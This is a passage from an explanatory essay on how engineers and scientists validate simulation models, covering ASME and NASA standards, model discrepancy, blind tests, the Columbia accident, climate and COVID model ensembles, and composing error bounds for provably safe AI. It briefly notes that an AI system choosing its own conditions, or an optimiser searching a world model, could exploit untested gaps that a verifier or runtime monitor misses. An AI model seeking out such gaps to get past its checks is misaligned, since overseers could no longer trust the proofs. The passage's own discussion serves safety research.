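Suppose the engineer heats the real tank for nine minutes and measures 43.0 °C. The simulation with quarter-minute steps is 1.15 degrees too low, but some of that gap may not be the model's fault. V&V 20, a standard for fluid flow and heat transfer from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), combines three sources of uncertainty:

u = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_data²).

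The numerical part is about 0.07 degrees, half of the 0.14. Suppose the engineer knows the heater's rate with a standard deviation of 0.08 degrees a minute. Each extra degree a minute raises the final temperature by about 7.2 degrees, so the input part is 0.58 degrees. If the thermometer contributes 0.3, the three parts combine to 0.66 degrees. Doubling this for roughly 95 per cent confidence gives 1.3, so the model's own error is between 2.5 degrees too low and 0.2 degrees too high.

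This result applies to one temperature, one starting point and one heating time. The National Research Council concludes that it is unjustified to simply declare a model "validated", and that a proper validation statement has to name the quantity, the accuracy and the conditions.

It also warns against testing only whether the model and the data differ significantly. If the thermometer were uncertain by 3 degrees, the gap of 1.15 degrees would be well within the expected range, so the model would seem to agree with the measurement even though it could be more than 7 degrees too low. With very many precise measurements, the same test would reject a model that is wrong by a harmless hundredth of a degree. Estimating the error, with a range around it, avoids both problems.

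### A term for what the model gets wrong

The engineer could make the simulation agree with the measurement by raising the heater's rate from 3 to about 3.16 degrees a minute. That would be a mistake if the heater is fine and the model has left something out. Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a formula in 2001 that makes room for both explanations:

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε.

Here z is the observation and x is the conditions of the test, such as the heating time. The simulator's output is η, and θ is its unknown parameters, such as the heater's rate. The measurement noise is ε, and δ is the model discrepancy, the systematic difference between reality and the simulator that remains even with the best parameters. Statisticians usually describe δ with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves, here centred on zero.

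*Learning about physical parameters* (Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan, 2014) shows what happens without the discrepancy term. Its example is a simulator that assumes a machine's output is proportional to the effort put in, when the real machine also loses some work to friction. Suppose the true output is 0.65x/(1 + x/20) for an effort x, so the machine delivers 65 per cent of a tiny effort and a smaller share of a large one. An engineer fits "output = θx" to 11 measurements, evenly spaced from x = 0.2 to x = 4, with noise of standard deviation 0.01. The estimated efficiency is 0.563, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.560 to 0.565, far from the true value of 0.65. More data wouldn't help, because the model is misspecified. At an effort of 6, the engineer would predict an output of 3.38, give or take 0.015, but the machine would deliver 3.00.

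When Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan included the discrepancy, their predictions were correct within the range of the data, but they recovered the true parameter only when they also had realistic prior information about the discrepancy. The measurements constrain only the sum of θx and δ(x). An efficiency of 0.65 with a growing loss fits them as well as an efficiency of 0.56 with a small correction that is positive for weak efforts and negative for strong ones. There are no measurements beyond x = 4, so a Gaussian process centred on zero drifts back to zero there, and with the lower efficiency the prediction drifts towards the wrong line. The 11 measurements can't show which explanation is right, but an engineer who knows from physics that friction takes nothing at zero effort and an increasing share after that can favour the first.

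### Predictions made before the test

Engineers who know the result of an experiment can adjust a simulation until it agrees, sometimes without noticing. The National Research Council recommends holding some data back and predicting them, with stated uncertainty, before looking at them. In a blind test, outsiders run the experiment and keep the result secret until the predictions have been submitted.

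Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, organised a blind test of this kind in 2012, the first Sandia Fracture Challenge. Thirteen teams predicted how a crack would start and spread in a steel specimen with an unusual arrangement of holes. Their predictions varied widely even though they had the same information. The organisers also found that teams had difficulty quantifying the uncertainty of their predictions, which makes such ranges hard to rely on as bounds. The third challenge gave 21 teams a 3D-printed steel part with internal cavities and much more data on the material. All of them correctly predicted where the crack would start and roughly what path it would take, though they predicted the part's overall behaviour better than local strains.

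In 2000, the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory ran a turbine with a 10-metre rotor in a NASA wind tunnel and invited experts to make blind predictions of the measurements with their models. In the easiest conditions, with air flowing smoothly over the blades, the predicted power ranged from 25 to 175 per cent of the measured power. At higher wind speeds, where the air separates from the blades, it ranged from 30 to 275 per cent. Turbine models have improved since then, so these figures are a poor guide to current ones. But people relied on the tested models for design, and the size of the errors became clear only when the experts had to predict measurements they hadn't seen.

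Weather forecasters face a blind test every day. The National Research Council compares a year of next-day temperature forecasts for Norman, Oklahoma, with the measured highs. On 90 per cent of days, the US National Weather Service forecast was within 6 °F (about 3 °C), while a forecast that repeated today's temperature was within 14 °F. People can rely on the 6 °F figure for ordinary days in Norman without understanding the weather model. Most safety decisions have no comparable record because they concern events that have happened rarely or never.

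### Beyond the tested conditions

Suppose the tank's owner wants to extend the timer from nine minutes to twelve, and the limit is still 50 °C. The simulation predicts 47.2 °C, but the nine-minute test showed that its predictions may be up to 2.5 degrees too low. That test fits equally well with an error that stays the same and one that grows in proportion to the temperature rise. If the error stays the same, the water could reach 49.7 °C and the change is acceptable. If it grows, the water could reach 50.3 °C and the change is unsafe, even before the engineer allows for uncertainty about the heater.

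In a National Research Council example, a model with gravity but no air resistance predicts a bowling ball's fall well but is wrong for a basketball. A correction proportional to the height of the drop, and dependent on the ball's size and density, makes the model fit the data, which go up to 60 metres. But a ball that falls for long enough stops accelerating, and the corrected model can't reproduce that. A model with air resistance in its equations deserves more trust at 100 metres, because the physics of drag still applies there. Even so, the Council regards it as an open question how much wider the uncertainty should be for an untested height and type of ball.

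Extrapolation of this kind contributed to a fatal decision during the last flight of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. A block of insulating foam hit the wing during launch, and engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater. The block had about 400 times the volume of the pieces used in the tests behind the program. Crater predicted that the foam could have penetrated the full thickness of the heat-protection tiles, but the engineers discounted this because the program had overestimated damage in the earlier tests. The foam had broken the wing's leading edge, which is made of a different material, and seven astronauts died during re-entry. The earlier tests involved small pieces hitting tiles, so they gave no good reason to expect Crater to overestimate the damage from this impact.

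### Matching the evidence to the risk

NASA's standard for simulations grew partly out of the Columbia investigation. It uses two five-point scales, one for how much a decision depends on the simulation and one for how bad the consequences of a wrong decision could be. If the simulation is the only evidence and an error could kill someone, engineers should follow the whole standard. If there are ample tests of the real system and the simulation adds little, managers decide how much of the standard to apply, even when an error could kill someone.

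Engineers then rate the evidence itself on several factors. For validation, the levels are as follows.

| Level | What engineers compared the simulation with | Conditions covered | Results that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The real system in its real environment | The whole range of operation | All |
| 3 | The real system in a representative environment | A significant part of the range | All important ones |
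| 2 | A similar system | Some points within the range | At least some important ones |
| 1 | No measurements, but the concept suits the problem | None | None |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | None | None |

At levels 2 to 4, a more detailed simulation that has reached the same level can replace measurements. NASA requires engineers to work out and report the levels, but it doesn't set a minimum level for any decision. If engineers use a simulation outside the conditions in which they checked it, they have to attach a warning that states which limit they exceeded, by how much, and how this could affect the results. Such a warning would at least have shown the managers of the Columbia flight how far the foam was outside the range of the tests.

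ASME's V&V 40, for medical devices, also bases the evidence it requires on how much people rely on the model and the consequences of a wrong decision. V&V 10 covers solid mechanics, including how to design validation experiments. ASME's March overview (ASME, 2026) still links to the 2019 edition of V&V 10 and the 2018 edition of V&V 40, now under the prefix VVUQ, which adds "uncertainty quantification". The recent additions are companion documents, such as a 2025 guide to managing a model over its lifetime and a 2026 worked example on a component of artificial knees. A NASA handbook approved in February (NASA, 2026) explains how to apply the agency's standard to AI. A machine-learning model that replaces a detailed simulation in a critical decision must go through the same credibility assessment as any other model.

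These standards make weak evidence easier to see, but they leave people to decide how much evidence is enough. That is reasonable for a decision a committee makes once, but a poor fit for a verifier that has to approve thousands of an AI system's actions and needs a number to do so.

### Using the error bound in a proof

Suppose an engineer tests the tank under 59 conditions drawn at random from those it will meet in use, and the simulation is never more than 2.5 degrees too low. By the rule of three, she can be 95 per cent confident that the simulation stays within that limit in at least about 95 per cent of such conditions. A probabilistic specification may be able to use this result, but an AI system that picks its own conditions can end up in the other 5 per cent every time.

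To cover every condition in a range, the engineer also needs a limit on how quickly the error can change with the conditions. Suppose she tests starting temperatures of 15, 20 and 25 °C and finds that the simulation is at most 2.5 degrees too low at each. If she can show from the physics that the error changes by no more than 0.2 degrees for each degree of starting temperature, it can be at most half a degree worse between the tests. The simulated temperature plus 3 degrees is then a sound upper limit for any start from 15 to 25 °C, provided that the three error estimates are right. A proof can use that limit like any other bound in a world model, and a runtime monitor can prevent heating from starting if the water is outside the range.

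At 30 °C the same reasoning would allow an error of 3.5 degrees, but only if the limit of 0.2 still holds there, which none of the three tests tested. The monitor also can't check conditions that nobody thought to measure. For example, the National Research Council asks whether a leather basketball falls like a rubber one, but neither its model nor its data include the ball's material.

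## Why scientists trust models they know to be false

The tank's model gives all the water a single temperature. In a real tank, hot water rises, so the top can be several degrees warmer than the bottom. The single temperature is an idealisation, an assumption that a modeller knows to be false and makes anyway. Modellers idealise because simpler equations are easier to solve and understand, and often because nobody has the data that a more detailed model would need.

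Suppose the water averages 47 °C and the top layer reaches 51 °C. The average is good enough for working out the electricity bill, but not for proving that nobody will draw water above 50 °C.

### Adequacy for a purpose

Many scientists and philosophers therefore ask whether a model is adequate for a purpose rather than whether it is true. The philosopher Wendy Parker argues that adequacy depends on the user, the method and the circumstances, as well as on how well the model matches its object. The tank's model may be adequate for an engineer who adds five degrees to every answer and inadequate for one who doesn't, though both use the same equations. A model can also succeed once by luck, so safety work requires the stronger claim that it will very probably succeed in every use of a certain kind. A sound model is adequate for proving limits, even if it is inaccurate on most days. *Model Evaluation*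 (Parker, 2024) lists obstacles to judging models, such as scarce observations and opaque programs.

Wallis (2026) argues in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good test when the people who use data are not the people who generated it. A shared library of world models could have the same problem. A modeller who ignored the warm top layer might never learn that someone was using the model to prevent scalds.

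### The argument that validation is impossible

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994) that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system, such as the rock around a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. They take "verify" to mean "establish the truth of", which is possible only in a closed system, where people know everything that bears on the result. Pure mathematics can be closed in this way, but the rock at Yucca Mountain isn't. Modellers have incomplete data on its properties, usually measure them on samples much smaller than the model's cells, and need further assumptions to interpret the measurements.

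Good predictions don't remove the problem, because a different model could have made the same ones. When rain soaks into the ground and flows steadily towards a river, the water levels in wells depend on the ratio between how much rain soaks in and how easily water passes through the rock. If a modeller doubles both, the predicted levels stay the same, but pollution in the model travels twice as fast. The same records of water levels can therefore fit one model in which pollution reaches a drinking well in 20 years and another in which it takes 10.

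Oreskes and colleagues also cite a review of five studies that compared the predictions of groundwater models with what happened later. None of the models predicted accurately. In several cases, modellers had fitted the models to short records that didn't cover the range of natural conditions.

The argument from logic shows only that we can't be certain of any general claim about nature. Oreskes and colleagues accept that observations can support a model by degrees. A safety proof also doesn't need a true model. For example, a modeller who keeps both groundwater models can conclude that the pollution takes at least 10 years, provided that she has other evidence against faster flows. The five failures are a stronger reason for caution, because they involved models that experts had already matched to data.

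### When false models agree

In 1966, the biologist Richard Levins proposed learning from false models by looking for a result that several of them share despite their different simplifications. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Philosophers call this robustness analysis, and its argument has four premises.

1. The models share a core assumption and differ in their simplifications.
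2. Every model implies the same result.
3. The simplifications between them cover the possibilities that matter.
4. The core assumption is true of the real system.

If the first three premises are true, the result comes from the core and not from any one simplification. The fourth premise is needed to conclude that the result holds in the world.

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, uses the example of predators and their prey. In the simplest model, V is the number of prey and P the number of predators:

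V′ = rV − aVP, P′ = baVP − mP.

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m the death rate of the predators, a the rate at which each predator catches prey, and b the rate at which it turns them into young. Over time, the predator population averages r/a and the prey population averages m/(ab). If r and m are both 0.5 per month, a is 0.01 and b is 0.1, these averages are 50 predators and 500 prey.

Suppose a farmer sprays a pesticide that kills both predators and prey, lowering the prey's growth rate r to 0.4 and raising the predators' death rate m to 0.6. The predators fall to 40 and the prey rise to 600, so the spray makes the pest problem worse. Biologists call this result the Volterra principle. If the land can support only 2,000 prey, the populations no longer cycle forever, but the spray still raises the prey from 500 to 600, while the predators fall from 37.5 to 28. Weisberg reports that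 the principle also holds in a model where predators get full.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement between models isn't evidence about nature. Agreement shows that a shared result is true only if we know that at least one of the models is true. Levins wanted to rely on agreement between models that everyone knows to be idealised, so the objection applies to the usual case.

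Levins replied that modellers use observation to choose the core and again to test its predictions. Weisberg adds that the method establishes only that the result follows if the core is present and nothing interferes. The evidence for that claim comes from the past success of such equations in describing populations. *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation* similarly argues that agreement among models can strengthen the link between the core and the result by showing that the other assumptions aren't responsible for the result.

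Orzack and Sober are right that agreement among models alone doesn't establish a fact about the world. The replies show that it can still remove the worry that a particular simplification produced the result, but not doubts about what all the models have in common. Suppose the predators also fight over nesting sites, and each predator present raises every predator's death rate by 0.02. The spray then lowers the average number of prey from 1,500 to 1,400. None of the three models above includes fighting, so their agreement doesn't reveal this effect.

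When models share assumptions, their agreement can be very weak evidence that they are right. Suppose five models each answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. If all five agree, the chance that they are wrong is about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that a mistake in shared code makes all five wrong together. Each model then has a 28 per cent chance of being wrong before anyone compares them, and about a 25 per cent chance after all five agree. The chance falls so little because a shared mistake always makes the models agree, while independent errors often make them disagree.

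### Climate models and equal votes

Climate scientists learn from many models at once by comparing them. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) gives modelling centres around the world a common set of experiments with the same inputs. *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* (Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) explains that each centre builds its model differently, so the comparison shows where models agree. But the centres also borrow code and ideas from each other. In 2011, Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated that 24 models from an earlier phase of CMIP were equivalent to only about 7.5 to 9 independent ones.

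For years, scientists usually averaged climate models with equal weight, because the average had done better than any single model. That stopped working in the sixth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP6). *Climate simulations* (Palm, 2022), a NASA summary of a *Nature* comment by Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, reports that about a quarter of the CMIP6 models are too sensitive to carbon dioxide. In Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem*, Hausfather says that about 20 per cent of CMIP6 models warm by 5 °C or more when carbon dioxide doubles. Many of the overly sensitive models treat clouds and ice in more sophisticated ways than their predecessors, so adding realism to one part didn't reliably improve the whole model.

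In its Sixth Assessment Report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) stopped treating climate models' projections of global temperature as equally plausible. *Too Hot To Be True* (Lange, 2022) reports that the evidence against the hot models came from ancient climates, surface temperature measurements, ocean heat and models of physical processes. The IPCC combined the models with this evidence to produce "assessed warming", and the magazine Reason reports that this lowered the projections by 0.2 to 0.7 °C, depending on the emissions scenario.

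If eight models predict 3 degrees of warming and two predict 5, the plain average is 3.4 degrees. If the evidence justifies giving each of the two hotter models a tenth of the weight of each other model, the average falls to about 3.05. The choice of weights depends on the question. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) points out that climate scientists gave some models less weight when estimating future warming but not when estimating certain other variables, and treats this as a case of judging adequacy for a purpose.

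The seventh phase, CMIP7, had only begun to produce results by mid-2026. In May, Dingley and colleagues expected a group of more than 30 centres to provide the first data by summer, and recommended wider publication by the end of the year. On 4 June, CMIP (2026) announced that its system was ready to publish data. Scientists have built a tool that quickly compares the new models with observations. The tool should expose hot models sooner, but it can test them only against climates that people have observed.

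### Combined forecasts of COVID-19

Epidemic forecasters could check their combined forecasts within weeks. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected predictions from more than 90 research groups and combined them every week. Estee Cramer and colleagues reported in 2022 that the combined forecast of deaths was the most consistently accurate through October 2021. Individual models varied widely in accuracy, and only two-thirds of the 27 evaluated did better than a simple baseline.

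The Hub's forecasts of cases were much less reliable when the epidemic was changing quickly. In 2024, Velma Lopez and colleagues examined about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams. The combined forecasts again did better than other approaches. But during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true number of cases less than half the time.

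An average over the whole period can hide this failure. If 95 per cent intervals cover 95 per cent of outcomes in nine weeks out of ten but only 45 per cent in the tenth, they still cover 90 per cent overall. A hospital that used them to plan its beds would find them unreliable when it most needed the beds. Combining models reduces errors when some are too high and others too low, but it can't correct an error that most of them share, such as missing the start of a wave.

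### A small error in the equations

Roman Frigg and colleagues argued in 2014 that even a tiny mistake in a model's equations can ruin probability forecasts. Their example is a pond of fish, where p is the population as a fraction of the largest possible. A forecaster uses the logistic map, a standard simple model of growth with limited resources:

p′ = 4p(1 − p).

Here p′ is the population one step later. The real fish follow a slightly different rule:

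p′ = 0.9 × 4p(1 − p) + 0.1 × (16/5) p(1 − 2p² + p³).

The two rules never differ by more than 0.005 in a single step. But each step can magnify earlier differences, so a population that starts at 0.2 soon departs from the forecast.

| Step | Forecaster's rule | Real fish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.635 |
| 3 | 0.289 | 0.272 |
| 5 | 0.585 | 0.660 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.931 |

Suppose the forecaster knows the starting value only to within 0.0001 and allows for that. After eight steps, the model gives a range of about 0.37 to 0.43, while the real population is between 0.91 and 0.95. The model therefore assigns zero probability to the range where the population is certain to be. Measuring the starting value more precisely would only make the forecaster more confident in the wrong range.

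Frigg and colleagues concluded that such errors threaten the use of nonlinear models for detailed climate projections. William Goodwin and Eric Winsberg replied in 2016 that the danger is overstated, partly because climate projections describe long-run patterns rather than the exact state on a given date. Winsberg and other colleagues later argued that the mathematics doesn't show that most small errors have large effects this quickly.

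The fish example partly supports both sides. The model is useless for predicting the population at step 8, but over a long run the population is above 0.9 about a fifth of the time under both rules. Nobody has proved a similar match for climate models, so the example shows only that long-run averages can stay accurate despite an error that ruins the forecast for a particular time.

A verifier could avoid the false confidence by allowing an error of 0.005 at every step. The range would then be about 0.25 to 0.33 after three steps, which is sound and useful. After eight steps it would run from 0 to 1, which is vacuous.

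### What independent reviewers catch

Some institutions require people who didn't build a model to examine it. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, asking banks to have independent staff check a model's design, monitor its performance and compare its predictions with outcomes. They also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people with the authority to get a model changed.

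Review of this kind can miss simple mistakes. In January 2012, reviewers at JPMorgan Chase approved a new model of how much one of the bank's portfolios might lose. A spreadsheet behind the model was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new values, but it divided by their sum. A rise from 100 to 110 therefore counted as about 4.8 per cent instead of 9.5. The error made the portfolio look less risky. The bank lost about 6 billion dollars on the portfolio that year and found the error when it investigated the losses.

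In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists independent challenge among the practices that remain. But RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the agencies as saying the guidance sets no enforceable standards and banks won't face criticism for not complying. According to RiskTemplate (2026), a trade blog, the guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI.

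In March 2020, Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything to slow COVID-19. The group's epidemic model influenced policy before outsiders reviewed it. When the group released a cleaned-up version of its program, critics found that it could give different results from identical settings. Stephen Eglen of the University of Cambridge then ran the program and obtained results close to the published ones.

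That check showed that the program produced the published figures, but not that the figures were good predictions. A 2021 study by Wouter Edeling, Peter Coveney and colleagues found that the results were most sensitive to 19 of the program's 940 inputs, and that the program could amplify uncertainty about these inputs by up to 300 per cent in its output. Nobody could test the main projection directly, because people and governments changed their behaviour.

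### Using expert trust as a premise

When experts call a model adequate, they usually mean that it is typically accurate when careful people use it, so their judgement can't replace the premise that the model allows everything relevant that the real system can do. It can support that premise if they judged the model as an upper limit on the system's behaviour, rather than as a best estimate, and under the conditions in which it will be used for verification, including an optimiser that searches it for errors.

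A group of models can provide such a limit if the proof uses the worst prediction, as the Bayesian guardrail does. Suppose five models predict that the sea will rise by 60, 70, 75, 80 and 110 centimetres. A proof that a sea wall is high enough should use 110. The proof then requires only that one model predict a rise at least as large as the actual one, which is a weaker condition than Orzack and Sober's requirement that one model be true. But a shared flaw can still make all five predictions too low.

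Giving a hot model less weight improves the best estimate, but leaving it out of a safety proof may make the proven limit unsound. If a planner drops the 110-centimetre model because the evidence makes such a rise only 5 per cent likely, the stated chance of failure has to include that 5 per cent.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme on AI and formal verification, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI systems produce more of the proofs. She wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions, and JPMorgan's spreadsheet is a good test case for them. Dividing by a sum is valid arithmetic, so a proof checker would have accepted the formula unless someone had specified that it should use the average.

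## Joining models across scales, and the formal languages for it

A 100-litre tank holds about 3 × 10²⁷ water molecules, and the tank's model describes them all with one temperature. Physicists call replacing a detailed description of a system with one that has fewer variables coarse-graining. Engineers do the same whenever they build a large model out of simplified parts. A proof about the large model needs a bound on the error that each simplification adds.

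### When a coarse law closes

A coarse law closes if its variables determine their own future. Suppose every part of the water cools by 0.05 degrees a minute for each degree it is warmer than the room. The average temperature then follows the same rule, so an engineer can predict the future average from the current average alone.

Now suppose the water loses heat only through its surface. The loss depends on the temperature of the top layer, and the same average can go with a warm top layer or a hot one. The law for the average no longer closes, but the engineer can still limit the error. If measurements show that the top layer is never more than 4 degrees warmer than the average, the water loses at most 0.2 degrees a minute more than the simple model predicts. After t minutes of heating, the model's average is too high by at most

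4 × (1 − e^(−0.05t)) degrees,

which is about 1.45 degrees after nine minutes and never more than 4. Proved error bounds between two levels generally look like this. They limit the error in one coarse quantity over some period, provided that the detailed system meets a condition, and somebody has to check the condition.

Clouds are much harder. Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells, often about 100 kilometres wide, far larger than most clouds. Suppose the relative humidity in a cell averages 90 per cent, and cloud forms wherever it exceeds 100. If the humidity is spread evenly between 70 and 110 per cent, a quarter of the cell is cloudy. If it is spread between 85 and 95, there is no cloud. Modellers therefore estimate cloud cover with a formula based on the cell's averages, and fit its constants to observations. The fit may fail in a warmer climate that nobody has observed, and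 no theorem bounds the error. Differences in how models treat clouds help to explain why some recent climate models predict too much warming.

### From molecules to fluids

Mathematicians have proved some links between levels. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a derivation of the laws of fluid motion from Newton's laws for individual particles, by way of Boltzmann's kinetic theory. Boltzmann's equation describes how many molecules at each place have each velocity. In a thin gas it needs no separate information about pairs of molecules, because two molecules about to collide have almost never influenced each other before, so their velocities are nearly independent. Frequent collisions then bring the velocities at each place into a bell curve that depends only on the local density, average velocity and temperature, which are the variables of the fluid equations.

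*Hilbert's sixth problem* (2025), by Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma, proves both steps for a gas of hard balls. The fluid equations appear only as the collision rate goes to infinity, so the derivation of Boltzmann's equation must hold for long times, which was the difficult part. *On particles and waves* (2026), an overview congratulating Deng on his Fields Medal, credits the work with settling Hilbert's question for a rarefied gas of this kind.

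*Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025) argues that the result describes "a rescaled gas—not a true fluid". The objection is fair for the tank, because molecules in liquid water are always close to their neighbours, whereas the balls in the theorem take up a share of the space that shrinks to zero. The theorem also describes a limit, with ever more and ever smaller balls, but a verifier would need to know the size of the error for a particular box of gas with a particular number of molecules.

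### Deriving a world model from physics

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) claim that people can precisely model physical, digital and social systems as formal systems. Dalrymple and colleagues place models that people have verified against physical law at level 4 of a 0-to-5 scale, above models that human experts have audited. At level 5, the specification has to hold in every possible world, so there is no world model. To reduce the immense computation, they suggest combining approximate models as modules, just as scientists treat fluids as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms.

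This plan needs accurate basic laws, a proved error limit for each layer, and enough knowledge of the starting state. Physicists have good reason to trust the basic laws under everyday conditions. The error limits are the weak point. Mathematicians took more than a century to link two layers for an idealised gas, and a liver cell is much further removed from Newton's laws than a gas is. The claim about social systems is weaker still, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect to use less rigorous models there.

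Engineers can sometimes skip the intermediate models. Energy conservation holds whatever the molecules do, so a fuse that limits the electricity entering a tank also limits the tank's average temperature. This one-line argument is a sound abstraction of physical law. The fuse doesn't limit the temperature of the top layer, because the same total energy can be spread in many ways. Conservation laws can therefore limit totals, such as heat, mass and charge, but they don't help predict whether a molecule will bind to a particular protein.

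### How errors add

Suppose an engineer models a factory with ten modules, and at every step, whatever has happened so far, each module's probabilities are within 0.01 of the true ones. To bound the total error, we can imagine replacing the real factory with the model, one module and one step at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of any outcome by at most 0.01. A run of 100 steps takes 10 × 100 = 1,000 replacements, so the total error is at most 10. This bound gives no information, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

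To guarantee a total error of at most 1 per cent, the engineer has to keep each module's error within 0.00001. Testing can hardly establish that, because estimating a probability near one half to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 10,000 trials, and estimating it to within 0.00001 takes about 10 billion. Some errors cancel, so the real total may be far below the bound, but the engineer can't count on it.

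Some systems gradually forget their past, which mathematicians call contraction. Suppose each step adds a new error of at most δ and shrinks the earlier error to at most 0.9 times its size. The total is then at most

δ × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10δ,

however long the run. With ten modules that are each wrong by 0.01, δ is 0.1, so the bound is 1 and still useless. But a total of 1 per cent now requires only 0.0001 per module, and the same figure is enough for a million steps. Without contraction, a million steps would require each module to be within one in a billion.

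Contraction limits the error in the factory's state at any one moment, but not the error in the chance that an accident has already happened, because a factory that has burned down doesn't return to normal. If the model puts the chance of fire at zero and the real chance is 0.0001 at each step, the real chance of a fire within 10,000 steps is 63 per cent, while the model's estimate is still zero.

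A contracting system is most useful when the specification is a fixed limit. If the tank model gains at most 0.2 degrees of new error each minute and its old error shrinks by a tenth, it is never wrong by more than 2 degrees, so a proof with a 2-degree margin holds forever. If the old error instead grew by a tenth each minute, the bound after 100 minutes would be more than 27,000 degrees. Weather behaves more like this second case. Small errors in today's winds grow until, after roughly two weeks, the forecast is no better than the seasonal average. Even a perfect derivation of the fluid equations from molecules wouldn't remove this limit.

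### Assumptions and guarantees

The factory example required each module to be accurate whatever the others do, which is hard to achieve. A model of a radiator, for instance, may be accurate only for water below a certain temperature. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli addressed this with assume–guarantee reasoning, which gives each part an assumption about what enters it and a guarantee about what leaves it.

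Suppose a boiler and a radiator form a loop. If water enters the boiler at 40 °C or less, it leaves a minute later at 47 °C or less. If water enters the radiator at 47 °C or less, it leaves a minute later at 40 °C or less. If both limits hold at the start, the radiator's guarantee satisfies the boiler's assumption for the next minute, and the boiler's guarantee satisfies the radiator's. So the water never exceeds 47 °C anywhere in the loop.

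This circular-looking argument is valid only because of the starting condition and the delay. If all the water starts at 80 °C, both conditional claims are still true, but neither applies to this water. If the parts reacted to each other instantly, "the boiler is safe if the radiator is" and "the radiator is safe if the boiler is" could both be true while neither part was safe.

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, write the conditions for one part as

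φ(s) and α(i) imply φ(u(s, i)), and φ(s) implies γ(v(s)).

Here s is the part's state, i is its input, u gives the next state, and v gives the output. The condition φ picks out the safe states, α is the assumption about inputs, and γ is the guarantee about outputs. If a part is in a safe state and its input satisfies α, its next state is also safe. In any safe state, its output satisfies γ. When engineers connect several parts, they must also check that the parts' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside world, imply every part's assumption, and that the parts' guarantees imply the guarantee for the whole.

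Ten parts with 1,000 states each have 10³⁰ combined states, which no computer can check one by one. Checking the parts separately takes only ten checks of 1,000 states, plus a check of the connections between them. But this method covers only connections that someone has written down. At Fukushima, the same flood of seawater disabled backup generators that a calculation might have treated as separate.

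### Boxes and wires

Category theory is a branch of mathematics about how things combine, and its users treat a model as a diagram of boxes joined by wires. For example, a wire labelled "hot water, °C" might run from a "boiler" box to a "radiator" box, with another labelled "return water, °C" running back and a third, "power, kW", entering the boiler from outside. Only the power wire would cross a line drawn around both boxes, so the pair is itself a box with one input and can go into a larger diagram.

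The labels are types, so software can reject a connection from a wire in kilowatts to an input in degrees. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 partly because one program supplied figures in pound-force seconds to another that required newton-seconds.

A diagram also needs a meaning, such as a set of differential equations for each box. The meaning respects the wiring if joining the boxes and then working out the equations gives the same result as working out each box's equations and then joining those. An engineer can then replace the radiator without redoing the work on the boiler. Some kinds of meaning, such as a worst case for each box, lack this property. If the boiler is at its worst on the coldest days and the radiator on the warmest, adding their worst cases overstates the worst case for the whole system.

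### Composing proofs of stability

Capucci and Myers use this approach to combine Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system settles down. Such a function is zero at the system's resting point and falls as the system moves towards it, like the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction.

Suppose a tank's temperature is x degrees above its resting value and returns at a rate of 0.05x degrees a minute, while an unexpected heat source adds up to 0.1 degrees a minute. Take φ = x² as the Lyapunov function. Its rate of change is at most 0.2 − 0.05x², so it falls whenever x is above 2. We therefore know, without solving the tank's equation, that the temperature ends up at most 2 degrees above its resting value.

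Suppose this tank warms a second one, whose temperature y follows y′ = 0.05x − 0.05y. The rate of change of y² is at most 0.05x² − 0.05y². If we add the two tanks' functions, the second tank's +0.05x² cancels the first tank's −0.05x², so a large x no longer guarantees that the total falls. If we instead count the first tank's function twice, the total changes at a rate of at most 0.4 − 0.05x² − 0.05y², so the pair provably settles.

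Capucci and Myers use "slack" to mean the amount of decay that a connection uses up. Combining connections adds their slacks, and the proof still holds if the parts have some decay left over. This is similar to the small-gain theorem in robust control. Capucci and Myers provide the algebra and leave practical software to future work.

### Joining sets of probabilities

A credal set contains every probability distribution that might be true. Two programs that connect the same steps in the same way can produce different credal sets if they run independent steps in a different order. *Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024) shows this with short programs that toss a fair coin and draw from an urn with unknown contents.

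In one program, both sides of a coin share a single draw from an urn. If the draw is "true", the outcome is red. If it is "false", the outcome is green on heads and blue on tails. Green and blue are therefore equally likely, so a bet that wins £100 on blue and loses £100 on green breaks even on average. In another program, each side of the coin has its own urn. The outcome can then be red on heads and blue on tails, so the same bet can be worth anything from −£50 to £50 on average.

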